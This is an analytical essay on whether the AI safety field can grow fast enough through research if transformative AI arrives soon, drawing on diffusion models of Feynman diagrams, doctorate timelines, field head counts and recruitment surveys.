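# Is Research-Led Growth of the AI Safety Field Too Slow if Advanced AI Comes Soon?

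## How can research make the AI safety field grow?

The AI safety field consists of the people and organisations working to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, through technical research or policy work. Technical researchers study what goes on inside AI models, test them for dangerous abilities, and design safeguards that users cannot easily remove. Policy researchers work on laws, standards and international agreements. The field is young and small. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts over a thousand full-time workers in 2025. When the research organisation FAR.AI held a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, alongside one of the main machine-learning conferences, nearly 200 people came from AI companies, universities, governments and safety organisations. FAR.AI's *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* reports that much of the day was spent on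 the shortcomings of current tools, such as tests that rely on human experts to mark the answers of models that now outperform them.

*Direct research* is work on the safety problems themselves. *Field-building* is work meant to increase the number or ability of people in the field, such as writing a course, finding mentors for students, organising a conference, managing researchers or making grants. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, calls this capacity-building. Its capacity-building team, which now focuses on AI, gave away over $150 million in 2025. The grantees include training programmes, which are courses, bootcamps and mentored fellowships that prepare people for safety work over weeks or months.

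The usual argument for field-building is that recruiting people can achieve more than spending the same time on direct work. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, Bergal (2026), who makes grants for Coefficient Giving, compares spending a small amount of time on direct work with using it to bring an equally talented friend into direct work for the rest of the friend's career. Recruiting the friend would nearly double what the two of them achieve, though Bergal notes that the comparison depends on how persuadable such friends are and how good the forgone direct work would have been.

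Direct work is valuable partly because it can also bring people into the field. *Research-led growth* is growth that comes from published research attracting and equipping new researchers. Bergal acknowledges that direct work can do this by "creating evidence that there's important work to be done". Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, told her that he considers direct work and capacity-building complementary, and that people doing direct work should spend more of their time on capacity-building.

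### From a paper to a new researcher

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn gave the classic account of how research attracts people to a field. He argued that works such as Newton's *Opticks* and Franklin's *Electricity* set a field's problems for generations because they were novel enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. Franklin's theory explained the Leyden jar, a new device for storing electric charge, and this did the most to persuade other electricians. Although the theory could not explain why two negatively charged bodies repel each other, his successors adopted it, stopped arguing about fundamentals and turned to narrower, more exacting experiments.

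Kuhn had a handful of classics in mind, and an ordinary paper has far less influence. There is a more detailed record for Feynman diagrams, the line drawings that physicists have used since the late 1940s to organise calculations about particles. In *The power of a good idea*, Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues (2005) studied how the diagrams spread in the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union. They counted users by going through each country's main physics journal page by page, and used letters, lecture notes and interviews to establish who had been in contact.

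A paper can draw people into a field only if they notice it. This can happen quickly in machine learning, where researchers have largely abandoned journals for preprint servers, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, so a result can circulate as soon as it is written up. But researchers can notice a paper without taking up its methods. In the early years, physicists often cited the founding papers on Feynman diagrams without using the technique, which is one reason Bettencourt and colleagues had to count its users by hand. Research also tends to go unnoticed outside its own discipline. *Can epidemic models describe the diffusion of topics across disciplines?* (2009) followed research on kinesin, a protein that carries loads inside cells, and estimated incubation periods of roughly 4 to 15.5 years as the topic moved between disciplines. The study was a proof of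 concept on one topic, so the range is only suggestive.

The reader must then come to believe that the problem is real and that somebody like them could make progress on it. People can hold the first belief for years without the second. Neel Nanda, now a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Bergal that as a student he considered AI safety "kind of weird and vague". Talking to people who did experimental work at AI companies gave him a much clearer idea of what the job could be, though a paper might have done the same. *The role of academia in AI safety* calls for more peer-reviewed papers to meet this need, since a field that wants to persuade outsiders has to show them concrete solutions to concrete problems.

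Readers persuaded by a paper still need somewhere to start, and the paper may give them a method or an open question small enough for a newcomer to attempt. Feynman diagrams were an unusually helpful method. In quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electric charge, a second-order calculation has about ten terms and an eighth-order calculation has nearly a thousand, with infinities that must cancel exactly among them. After Freeman Dyson showed that the diagrams could keep the terms in order, young theorists could do many more calculations.

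Newcomers then need a teacher, often someone who wrote the paper or learned from those who did. Over 80% of the early users of the diagrams in each country were graduate students or postdocs when they began; older physicists did not retrain. Although papers attracted these people, nearly all of them had dealt repeatedly with others who already knew the technique. Bettencourt and colleagues knew of only one case in which a few physicists learned it well enough from articles or textbooks alone. Personal teaching may be less necessary for a machine-learning paper that comes with working code, which a competent programmer can run the same afternoon. Where teaching does matter, so does the author's interest in mentoring. An academic can do research most of the time and still train dozens of students, as 80,000 Hours points out, but one who cares little for mentoring will not develop much talent.

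When the newcomer publishes in turn, the cycle starts again and growth can compound. Bettencourt and colleagues described this with equations from the study of epidemics. In one version, each user of the technique starts new learners at a rate $\beta$ per year, learners become users at a rate $\epsilon$, and people leave the field at a rate $\mu$. While almost everyone nearby has yet to meet the technique, the number of further users whom one user produces over a whole career is

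$$R_0 = \frac{\beta}{\mu} \times \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon + \mu}$$

The left-hand factor is the number of people a user gets to start learning the technique during an average stay of $1/\mu$ years. The right-hand factor is the share of them who finish learning it before dropping out. If $R_0$ is above 1, the technique spreads.

The average estimate of $R_0$ was about 23 for the United States and 105 for Japan. A more elaborate version of the model, which fitted the data better, gave about 15 and 65, so the exact figures are uncertain. The estimates are high because physicists kept using the diagrams, and could keep teaching them, for decades, not because they picked them up quickly. With $\beta$ close to one a year in the United States, a new user would have started about five people in the first five years, some of whom would still have been learning at the end, and most of the 23 much later.

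*Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields* (2008), a follow-up by Bettencourt and other colleagues, reported that similar equations describe the growth in the number of authors across several new fields. A good fit does not show that papers drew those authors in. American physics was expanding very fast after the war, with more than ten times its pre-war federal funding, and the students who took up Feynman diagrams would probably have become physicists anyway. The diagrams changed the work they did as physicists. If safety papers have the same effect, they will mostly redirect people who were already heading into machine learning, which would still make the AI safety field grow.

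### Dafoe's two models of research

In *AI Governance*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe (2020) considered how much of the value of research comes from this sort of effect rather than from its findings. He reasoned that someone, perhaps an AI researcher, a chief executive, a general or a head of state, will eventually have to make a decision that matters. Research helps by supplying assets that improve that decision, and people differ over which assets they have in mind.

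In what Dafoe calls the product model, research is valuable mainly for its written answers to specific questions. Research on a Covid-19 vaccine fits this model well, because funders could foresee what a usable vaccine would be worth. In the field building model, most of the value comes from how the work benefits the people around it. Researchers become more competent by doing it, and specialists from other disciplines contribute their expertise. Thoughtful people gain authority and prestige. The philosopher Toby Ord made a similar argument in 2014, that early research earns a field credibility. The network of researchers grows until it can take in more junior people, who get training, credentials and jobs.

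Dafoe guessed that about 80% of the value of AI governance research lay outside the written product. For technical AI safety he put more weight on the product, though still less than half. He offered no calculation for either figure and argued from the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early on that the world would need some form of global control. But the attempt at international control in 1945–46 depended on bargains, bluffs, technical details and personalities that nobody could have planned for on paper. Dafoe thought it would have helped to have a supply of experts who could adapt what they knew and whom the people negotiating trusted. He likewise expected that any blueprint for AI written many years ahead would almost certainly fail, but that the people who had worked on it would be much better prepared.

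He nevertheless remarked, with some irony, that even on the field building model most people may do best to concentrate on producing good research rather than on recruiting. Similarly, governments award grants for basic science mainly on the merits of the research, then justify the spending by the trained people, networks and spin-off companies that result. These by-products presumably depend on the quality of the research, since writing a weak paper gives a student poor training and earns nobody much authority.

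Dafoe acknowledged that the product model fits better as a problem comes into focus, becomes urgent and requires a written solution, although experts' unwritten knowledge still matters. His essay assumed that AI would have its great effects over "the coming decades". By his reasoning, someone who expects those effects sooner has a reason to care more about findings and less about building the field.

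### What a deadline changes

*Transformative AI* is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the pace of scientific progress. A person's *timelines* are their estimate of when it will arrive, best given as a spread of probabilities. In December 2026, someone might give it a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, a 50% chance by 2035, and a 15% chance of arriving after 2060. *Short timelines* is the view that transformative AI will probably arrive within about five years. Current forecasts disagree on whether it will. The person in the example does not hold this view, but takes the possibility seriously.

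Recruiting and training researchers takes time now, and the benefits are spread over their careers. If transformative AI arrives three years into those careers, most of the benefits will come too late to affect how the technology turns out. Work that existing researchers do today is less likely to come too late, but other people may still need years to build on the results.

Bergal argues for more and better recruitment. She thinks many of the marginal hires at research and policy organisations would do more good by founding capacity-building organisations or helping to set their strategy. In the LessWrong discussion of *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, a reader asked whether timelines were a reason to prefer direct work. One participant replied that many newcomers, including some university students, do something useful within a year of getting involved, so most capacity-building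 looks very good even on very short timelines. This is one person's impression, but it comes from watching people enter the field. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told Bergal that Redwood and MATS, a mentored research fellowship, represented two philosophies of how to get more technical safety research done. He found it very unclear which was better, and thought that early advice against working on MATS looked wrong in hindsight.

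In *The Field of AI Alignment*, alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024) argues for raising the standard for recruits instead. He thinks student recruiting has filled the field with people who work on easy problems because they can't make progress on the hard ones. He does not base this argument on how soon advanced AI will come. He estimates that progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc. After trying to train people up to that level, he concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. His main proposal is to recruit people who have already done that study, so the field would not have to wait years for them to train. At least one reviewer of the essay objected that he had misdescribed the technical background of MATS fellows.

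One argument that research need not recruit slowly is that a safety paper's reader may be a physicist or machine-learning engineer who is already trained and needs only a problem to work on. Another participant in the LessWrong discussion disputed that newcomers need five or more years of research to contribute usefully, especially now that AI models can fill gaps in their knowledge. Still, papers take time to write, and Transformer reports that this deters safety researchers who now expect advanced AI sooner than they used to.

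## How long does it take a paper to produce a new researcher?

People who think research-led growth is too slow usually picture a student who has never done research, finds a safety paper convincing and starts an ordinary academic career. That student has to get some research experience, earn a doctorate, publish independently and eventually take on students. There are figures for how long most of these stages take, so they can be added up.

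### The academic route

Before a paper can produce a new researcher, someone has to write it, which takes months or a year according to *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who left a German doctoral programme in AI safety. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan similarly write in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* that testing a single empirical idea can easily take six months. AI tools are speeding up this work. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning meetings, told regular authors in its latest call for papers that they could perhaps finish the sort of project they submitted five years ago in half the time. But the organisers asked for slower and more complete work instead, so a typical accepted paper may take about as long as before.

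Peer review takes three or four months. Submissions for ICLR 2027 closed on 25 September 2026, and the conference expects to announce decisions 82 days later, on 16 December. The previous cycle took 120 days, from 24 September 2025 to 22 January 2026. This need not delay the reader, because ICLR allows preprints. Review matters more once the reader becomes an author, because doctoral programmes look for accepted papers.

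Those programmes are hard to get into. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, an applicant to one of the top twenty in machine learning would probably need something like a first-author paper at a workshop (a smaller meeting with a lower bar) and a third-author paper at a major conference. Applicants without these may have to spend a year or two as research assistants, and those posts are competitive too.

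The doctorate takes longest. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics tries to survey everyone who earns a research doctorate in the country. Its *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* covers the 1,772 people who earned one in computer science in the year to June 2024. Their median time to the degree was 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, 6.8 years from the start of graduate school and 8.0 years from the bachelor's degree, and their median age was 30.4. The median times were almost the same in 2023. These figures leave out students who quit. Doctorates are faster in some other countries, and *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* gives a range of three to seven years.

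Suppose a team starts work on a safety paper in December 2026. Writing it might take six months to a year. A reader might then spend one or two years as a research assistant, 5.7 years on a doctorate, and nine to sixteen months after graduation writing a first paper and getting it through review. That first paper would come out eight to ten years after the team began, between late 2034 and the end of 2036. Someone who gives transformative AI an even chance of arriving by 2035 would think it about as likely as not that the AI arrives before the reader's paper.

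If the reader starts supervising doctoral students straight after graduating, the first of those students will finish around 2040.

### Outreach is slow too

Outreach has these delays too, because they mostly come from training people. *Is the time crunch for AI Safety Movement Building now?* (Leong, 2022) describes a hypothetical local AI safety group. Its organiser spends two years developing a solid set of activities and two more scaling them up, then runs the group for five years. Each member trains for five years before contributing, then does useful work for another five. The whole process takes nineteen years without involving a paper. Leong, who recruits people to the field himself, concluded that anyone who might be good at this work should start soon, because the deadline for recruiting comes well before the deadline for research.

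It takes nineteen years for the last members to finish their five years of research, but someone who joins on the opening day and trains for five years can start useful work in year five. Someone who joins in year four, when the group reaches full size, can start in year nine. If transformative AI arrived ten years after the group began, most of the benefit would be lost, but the earliest members would have had some time to contribute.

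Thomas Woodside replied to Leong that the best time for this kind of recruiting had probably passed. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, were five years away, he expected recruiting undergraduates to "not matter at all". If it were ten years away, he thought the time for such recruiting was arguably almost over. He later added that he meant only undergraduates, and that the timetable would be different for talking to technology executives, policymakers or existing machine-learning researchers.

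Leong accepted that the crunch might already be over, and said he had written mainly for people with longer timelines. Whether Woodside is right depends on how long an undergraduate takes to become useful, and Woodside gave no figure for that. If it takes five years, as in Leong's hypothetical example, a five-year deadline leaves no time for research, and Woodside is right. If it takes only one year, the undergraduate has four years to do research before the deadline.

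### How delay affects compounding

*Generation time* is the time from one researcher's entry into the field to the entry of the researchers whom that person attracts or trains. Suppose the field has $N_0$ researchers today, each generation multiplies their number by $R$, and a generation takes $g$ years. After $t$ years the number of researchers is

$$N(t) = N_0 \times R^{t/g}$$

Here $R = 2$ means that each researcher brings in one more per generation and both stay. The $R_0$ of the epidemic model is instead the number of people someone recruits over a whole career, not including themselves.

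With $R = 2$ and a generation time of six years, the field grows by about 12% a year ($2^{1/6} \approx 1.12$). With a generation time of one year, it grows by 100% a year. The table starts from 1,000 researchers, roughly the size of the field in 2025.

| Years from now | Six-year generations, by the formula | Six-year generations, trained people only | One-year generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,122 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
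| 3 | 1,414 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 1,782 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
| 6 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 64,000 |

The formula overstates how quickly the slow route produces researchers. It gives 782 extra researchers by year five, but if recruiting starts today and training takes six years, all the recruits will still be students then and will become researchers in year six.

A smooth growth curve suits a field that has been recruiting for a long time, because some earlier cohort finishes training every year. The AI safety field already has doctoral students at various stages, so it would keep growing over the next five years even if every newcomer needed a doctorate. But those students became interested because of past events, and a paper published in 2027 will add no researchers before 2033 if its readers need six years of training.

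Nobody could find supervisors or jobs for 63,000 newcomers in six years, so the last column is not a forecast. It also assumes the same $R$ for both routes, which favors the fast one because a supervisor with six years can train several students at once. The slow route would need $R = 2^6 = 64$ to match annual doubling. The fast route would need an $R$ of only about 1.12 to match the slow route's 12% a year, which means one recruit a year for every eight researchers. So a fast route can recruit rather badly and still keep up in numbers, though the formula counts a researcher with a year's training the same as one with a doctorate.

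Researchers also do not start recruiting at their full rate as soon as they qualify. *A Population Model for the Academic Ecosystem* (2015), which covers computer scientists who published between 1960 and 2009, found that the likelihood of producing academic offspring rose steadily with academic age. Someone who starts contributing quickly may therefore still take years to bring in anyone else.

### Reaching a first contribution

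*Lead time* is the time from a person's first serious contact with the field to their first useful contribution. It is as long as a doctorate only if newcomers need the degree and contribute nothing useful before they get it.

Many employers do not ask for a doctorate. 80,000 Hours advises that most jobs do not need one, and has seen exceptionally talented people move into AI safety from other quantitative fields in less than a year. Google DeepMind's safety team once offered applicants for its research engineer role a rough test: anyone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours was probably worth interviewing. Three hundred hours is less than two months of full-time work. A hiring manager at Anthropic said the company would want to immediately interview anyone who could, with a few weeks' work, add a complex feature to a major machine-learning library or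 fix a very serious bug in it.

Both tests are for people who already program well. A software engineer might pass at once, but 80,000 Hours warns that others could need several years to reach that level.

In *How to become a mechanistic interpretability researcher*, Nanda (2025) gives a timetable for entering one branch of the field, the study of what goes on inside AI models. He allows at most a month of full-time work, about 200 hours, for the basics, assuming the learner already knows some Python and introductory machine learning. The learner then spends two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each. After that, the learner works in sprints of one or two weeks, dropping the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks very promising.

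Nanda also mentors on the MATS fellowship, and reports that people entirely new to the subject can often publish a paper at a top conference within a few months there. He has watched this happen repeatedly, so it is good evidence that a short lead time is possible. It is weaker evidence about the average reader of a paper, because his students had to apply for their places, and they work full-time and see an experienced researcher every week. He also considers interpretability unusually easy to learn alone, since it needs little computing power and experiments give quick results. Other kinds of safety research may take longer to learn. A conference paper is also not always a useful contribution. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, written by a former doctoral student, argues that most papers have no effect outside academia.

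Asya Bergal sees a wider range of newcomers through her grantmaking. She made the remark in the LessWrong discussion that many newcomers do something useful within a year, commenting as abergal under her own essay in 2026. She thought short timelines counted somewhat against recruiting much younger people, such as high-school students. Another commenter replied that even some of these younger recruits became useful within a year.

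Bergal did not say what share of newcomers manage this or what she counted as useful. A grantmaker is also likely to hear more about recruits who succeed than about those who drift away. Replying to Leong, a commenter called Justis gave the impression that many top safety researchers did strong work almost immediately or after about a year. That impression has the same selection problem, because we would expect top researchers to have started fast.

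Still, a few quick cases are enough to refute the claim that recruiting undergraduates cannot matter within five years. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* describes the career of Max Nadeau, who had already learned practical machine learning at college when he attended a small workshop in 2022. Someone he met there offered him a job as a teaching assistant on a machine-learning bootcamp at Redwood Research, with three weeks to learn the material. He expected to be away for three days but stayed six weeks, then took a semester off college to intern at Redwood. Bergal says she partly cherry-picked her examples, so they don't show what usually happens.

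Students who start with less experience take longer. In 2025 an organiser of the University of Chicago's AI safety group thought a first research project might save "very junior" students, such as impressive first-years with no research experience, about a year. The organiser thought they would probably still need three years or more to reach an organisation that does good research. This does not contradict Bergal, because the Chicago estimate starts with less experienced people and ends when they join such an organisation, by which time they may have contributed to a useful paper or two. Organisers of a similar group at Georgia Tech replied that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who sought research with them had no previous exposure to it, so such inexperienced students may be fairly rare among those who volunteer.

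People who run these groups disagree about whether graduate students contribute sooner than undergraduates. *The short timelines strategy for AI safety university groups*, from early 2025, recommended prioritizing graduate students and skilled researchers who could have a meaningful impact within two to three years. A commenter objected that people with little AI safety experience had often produced some of the best work, and that undergraduates would often look more promising over two years. The author found this encouraging because undergraduates are easier to involve.

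Neither side offered figures, but the commenter could be right. The essay points out that technical AI safety is faster to learn than an established field like physics because there is less foundational research to study, which reduces the advantage of extra years at university. Some doctoral students also have to work on a project their professor has a grant for, and may not be free to change subject. On the other hand, a graduate student who already runs machine-learning experiments and has a sympathetic supervisor should need very little time. John Wentworth thinks the hard problems demand roughly a physics postdoc's knowledge. If he is right, undergraduates may contribute quickly mainly because they work on easier problems.

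### Working independently and supervising others

New researchers usually depend on somebody else's judgement for their first contribution. Nanda advises beginners to work around their lack of *research taste*, the intuition for which ideas are worth pursuing, by extending an existing paper or taking a problem from a mentor. Taste is slow to develop because a researcher may learn whether an idea was good only when the project ends. Gleave and colleagues explain that a mentor helps a great deal with this because a student working alone might get meaningful feedback every six months, on finishing a project, whereas an experienced adviser can judge a new proposal every week.

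Even so, Gleave and colleagues estimate that becoming a *research lead* typically takes around five years. A research lead generates and chooses ideas, decides how to respond to the results and can eventually supervise junior researchers. They consider this path unattractive for someone who expects transformative AI within five years, but much stronger for someone who expects it in ten, because that leaves about five years to work as a lead.

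The more a lead achieves compared with other contributors, the shorter the remaining period needs to be. Suppose two people begin at the same time, and one starts contributing after a year while the other becomes a lead after five. If the lead achieves twice as much per year, the lead catches up in total output nine years after they began. If the lead achieves three times as much, this takes seven years. Both times would be shorter if we counted any useful work the future lead does during the first five years.

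Most research leads have doctorates, and Gleave and colleagues recommend one as the default for people who want to become leads. They say it is not the best preparation for most roles in AI safety. A strong empirical contributor will learn to run experiments more quickly by working as an engineer on a good team than by doing a doctorate. The objection that research-led growth is too slow is therefore much more convincing for research leads than for everyone else the field needs.

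Doctoral students can do useful research before they graduate, according to 80,000 Hours, which adds that the first couple of years of any career involve a lot of learning. Gleave and colleagues suggest that students work on other people's ideas for the first year or two and then increasingly on their own, so independent papers can appear well before graduation. Students can also leave early. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* says a doctorate "does not lock you in for 6 years", although quitting might upset some people. *Whether you should do a PhD doesn’t depend much on timelines* says that doctorates that serve only to build skills look worse on very short timelines, and that it is a mistake to begin one without first checking whether it is possible to go straight into the work.

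A few people come to lead research much faster. Neel Nanda, who has no doctorate, finished his undergraduate degree in 2020, spent a year on AI safety internships and then worked at Anthropic. He was working independently and about to join DeepMind when he recorded an interview for AXRP (2023), a podcast about research on AI risk. He later told 80,000 Hours that the lead of his new team stepped down a few months after he arrived and he ended up running it "by accident". He went from a first degree to leading a team in roughly three years, but he had known about the wider community since his teens and was lucky that the position opened up.

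The length of such a career also depends on when one starts counting. Marius Hobbhahn received the book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He took degrees in machine learning to prepare for safety work, began safety research on the side in 2022, paused his doctorate and, after attending MATS in early 2023, founded the safety organisation Apollo Research. He began safety research about seven years after receiving the book, and was running an organisation within a year or two of starting that research. Different starting points could explain much of the disagreement about lead times, since people who meet a newcomer only after they have studied machine learning can think they progressed very quickly.

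For compounding growth, the time it takes to become a supervisor matters more than the lead time. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that safety organisations lack senior researchers who can mentor and supervise junior ones. MATS acknowledges that these were interview impressions and not a quantitative study, but they fit the other evidence. A newcomer who contributes within a year adds to the field's output, but takes up some of supervisors' time and cannot yet supervise others.

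The growth formula should therefore use the generation time, which is how long a newcomer takes to start training others, rather than a lead time of one year. With $R = 2$, a generation time of five years gives growth of about 15% a year, and three years gives 26%. The true generation time may be shorter in places, because people teach before they are fully independent. In many well-run academic labs, as Gleave and colleagues describe, senior doctoral students guide new ones. A beginner's paper can also attract readers who then learn from someone else. But if transformative AI is five years away, most of what a new recruit can add will come from their own work, and very little from the people they train.

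## What has brought people into the field so far?

The AI safety field has recently grown about as fast as generation times of three to six years would suggest, or faster. It is less clear what brought people in, because the main surveys of how they got involved come from a funder of recruitment and mostly describe people who arrived before 2023.

### How many people work on AI safety

According to 80,000 Hours, only a few dozen people worked full time on the risks of advanced AI in 2017. Its figure for 2025 is over a thousand, based on Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents did technical work in September 2025 and 500 did non-technical work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. (Two people who each spend half their time on safety make one full-time equivalent.) In 2022, McAleese had estimated 300 technical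 and 100 non-technical.

He compiled the new figures by searching for organisations, helped by Google's AI model Gemini, then visiting their websites and estimating how many staff worked on safety. He found 70 technical organisations, three of which had closed, and 49 non-technical ones. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the European AI Office, head the two lists with 50 people each.

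He also fitted curves to the data from 2010 to 2025, which showed the number of technical workers growing by 21% a year and the number of technical organisations by 24%. A straight line fitted the non-technical figures well. He describes their growth as roughly 30% a year, though linear growth has no constant percentage rate.

The curve for technical workers probably understates how fast their numbers rose, because it counts each organisation's current staff from the year it was founded. It therefore shows 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. McAleese's head counts from 2022 and 2025 imply that the number of technical workers grew by 26% a year and the whole field by about 40%. Those rates could be too high if he missed more organisations in the first count than in the second.

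McAleese's method leaves out people whose employers do not present themselves as safety organisations. A commenter from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, pointed out that many academics work on safety without using that label, and that many Chinese groups were missing. The commenter's own centre was listed with 10 people but had closer to 18. McAleese accepted the general point. Somebody who divides the week between testing models on benchmarks and designing new alignment methods would not appear.

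Some of the figures are also too high. The count includes 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought that perhaps a quarter of them did relevant work. The technical list also includes MATS and two shared workspaces, Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London. These account for nearly 50 of the 600, and presumably many of their staff support other people's research instead of doing their own.

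About 240 of the technical workers were at organisations that started in 2023 or later. Such counts include only researchers employed in the field, so the figure partly reflects how much money there was for new organisations. If a paper persuaded a hundred students to enter the field but none of them found jobs in it, the count would stay the same.

There seems to be no equivalent head count for 2026, and the partial figures are hard to reconcile. 80,000 Hours reports an estimate by two field-building organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that programmes will train around 2,000 research fellows in 2026, more than the 1,100 people McAleese counted in the whole field. It also reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, now have full-time jobs in the field. That is close to McAleese's entire total, so BlueDot probably counts many jobs that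 he left out, and the field has probably grown since his count.

A narrower definition gives a much smaller field. In the LessWrong discussion *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment*, from June 2026, one participant guessed that a few hundred people did "direct alignment work", meaning research on making AI systems behave as intended. He was arguing against a post that put the number close to zero by excluding most work on current models.

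### Papers from outside the safety organisations

Conference papers include work by the academics whom McAleese could not find. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, published in mid-2026, used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at the ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences since 2019. The model classed 48 papers as AI safety in 2022, 101 in 2023, 370 in 2024 and 744 in 2025. The 2026 count was already 999 before NeurIPS, the last of the three conferences each year.

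The number of safety papers published each year grew more than fifteenfold between 2022 and 2025, while McAleese's estimate of technical workers only doubled. The people he counted are very unlikely to have become seven times as productive, so people he didn't count must have written most of the additional papers.

The same project searched the full texts for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. It found a link in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, but in only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available. The project estimates that the search missed about a tenth of the links to organisations, which would not change the result much. MATS led 48 of the safety papers over the whole period, more than any other organisation on the list but only 2% of the total.

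This is the best evidence that the field has been growing without much direct help from field-builders, but it has a large gap. The search covered authors' affiliations and acknowledgements, and people seldom thank the student group where they first heard about a subject. An author with no visible link to the safety organisations may still have taken a BlueDot course three years earlier.

How much the field has grown also depends on what counts as a safety paper. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which covers a wider set of conferences, counted 34 safety papers in 2020 and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4% of all papers accepted that year. *Brainrot* (2026) used a broader definition and found about 600 in 2022 and over 2,000 in 2025. Under that definition, the share of accepted papers rose only from 9% to 12%, while under the narrower definition in *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* it rose from 1%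 to 6% over the same years. Some authors who seem new to safety may already have been working on related problems, and changed topic only slightly before their papers met the stricter definitions.

Both of the narrower counts rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024. *Whose Safety?* reports an increase from 160 authors to 580. New doctoral students could not have caused this, because a student who became interested in 2022 would barely have started a doctorate by then. Most of the new authors must already have been doing machine-learning research or something close to it.

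What attracted them is less clear. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within a year or so anybody with a modest budget could study how a capable language model misbehaves. Influential safety papers, new government institutes and a great deal of news coverage appeared in the same period. 80,000 Hours attributes some of the field's growth to the surge of general interest in AI that followed. Annual totals cannot separate the effect of the papers from the effect of the models they were about.

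### What people say influenced them

The alternative is to ask people. Coefficient Giving has done this twice, in 2020, when its name was Open Philanthropy, and in 2023.

The first survey was sent to people the funder and its advisers judged likely to do a lot of good. Most of the 217 respondents worked on or were interested in *longtermist* causes, which are chosen for their effect on the long-run future and include AI safety. Eli Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* roughly divides the credit among the few largest influences each respondent named. About 40% went to organisations, 30% to individuals they had dealt with, 15% to books, blogs and other writing, and 10% to local groups and discussion forums.

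The 15% overstates research's share in one way, because much of that content was popular writing, and understates it in another, because some of the credit given to organisations and individuals belongs to places that did research and the people who worked there. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research institute at Oxford, was one of the organisations that scored best, and OpenAI scored nearly as well. Open Philanthropy noted that OpenAI's score owed a lot to its own employees, who tended to say that working there had increased the good they could do. They were crediting a job, which tells us little about how they first became interested in the field.

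Respondents were 20 on average when they first heard of effective altruism (the movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible) or related ideas. Few people that age read machine-learning papers for pleasure. They would more often have come across a technical paper later, once they were already interested and looking for a problem to work on.

In 2023 Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people who worked, or seemed likely to work, on preventing global catastrophes. They included staff at AI companies and safety organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. An open-ended question asked for the four most important influences on their careers. Bergal published the most common answers, some of which are below.

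| Influence | People naming it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research | 9 | 3% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |

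Yudkowsky has written about the dangers of advanced AI for over two decades, mostly in online essays. MacAskill, Bostrom and Ord are philosophers who have written both academic work and books for a general audience. The published list doesn't include any technical papers, either individually or as a category. It includes Redwood Research, but seven of the nine people who named it were thinking of its machine-learning bootcamps. 60% of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding.

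The survey is fairly strong evidence that student groups and career advice mattered a great deal to the people who answered it. A quarter of them named a university group unprompted, when they could have named a parent, a partner or a professor. The survey is much weaker evidence that papers did not matter.

Papers may be underrepresented on the published list partly because its smallest entries have five mentions each. Groups and conferences fall into a few categories, but there are thousands of papers, and different people will remember different ones. Ten papers with four mentions each would total 40, more than Yudkowsky received, but none of them would have made the list. The published entries total 426 mentions. If everyone filled all four places, there were 1,316 answers, so about two-thirds are missing from the list. Similarly, in the 2020 survey, Open Philanthropy could not match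 about 62% of the 867 influences people listed to any particular person, organisation, forum or piece of writing on its list. Many of the unmatched influences were things like a supportive family or an open-minded temperament.

The choice of respondents probably matters more. Bergal says Coefficient Giving found them in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building, and that respondents may have had the funder's grantees in mind because the funder was asking. A machine-learning professor who changed her research programme after reading a paper on adversarial attacks probably wouldn't have received the survey. The influences respondents reported also date mainly from 2020 to 2022, before the sharp rise in safety papers.

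The wording of the 2020 survey may also have discouraged people from naming papers. Respondents were asked what had increased the good they expected to do beyond the default for people of similar background and ability, and told to leave out experiences that most such people shared, such as going to university. They might have thought this ruled out a paper that every student in a machine-learning department had read, even if only one of those students acted on it.

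Finally, both surveys covered people who stayed in the field. Rose warns that the 2020 data consist mainly of success stories and include little about people who started on this path and left. Without data on those who left, we cannot compare how often each route succeeds. For example, if university groups persuade one member in fifty and papers persuade one serious reader in five, groups could still rank above papers in the surveys because they reach many more people.

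### How influences combine

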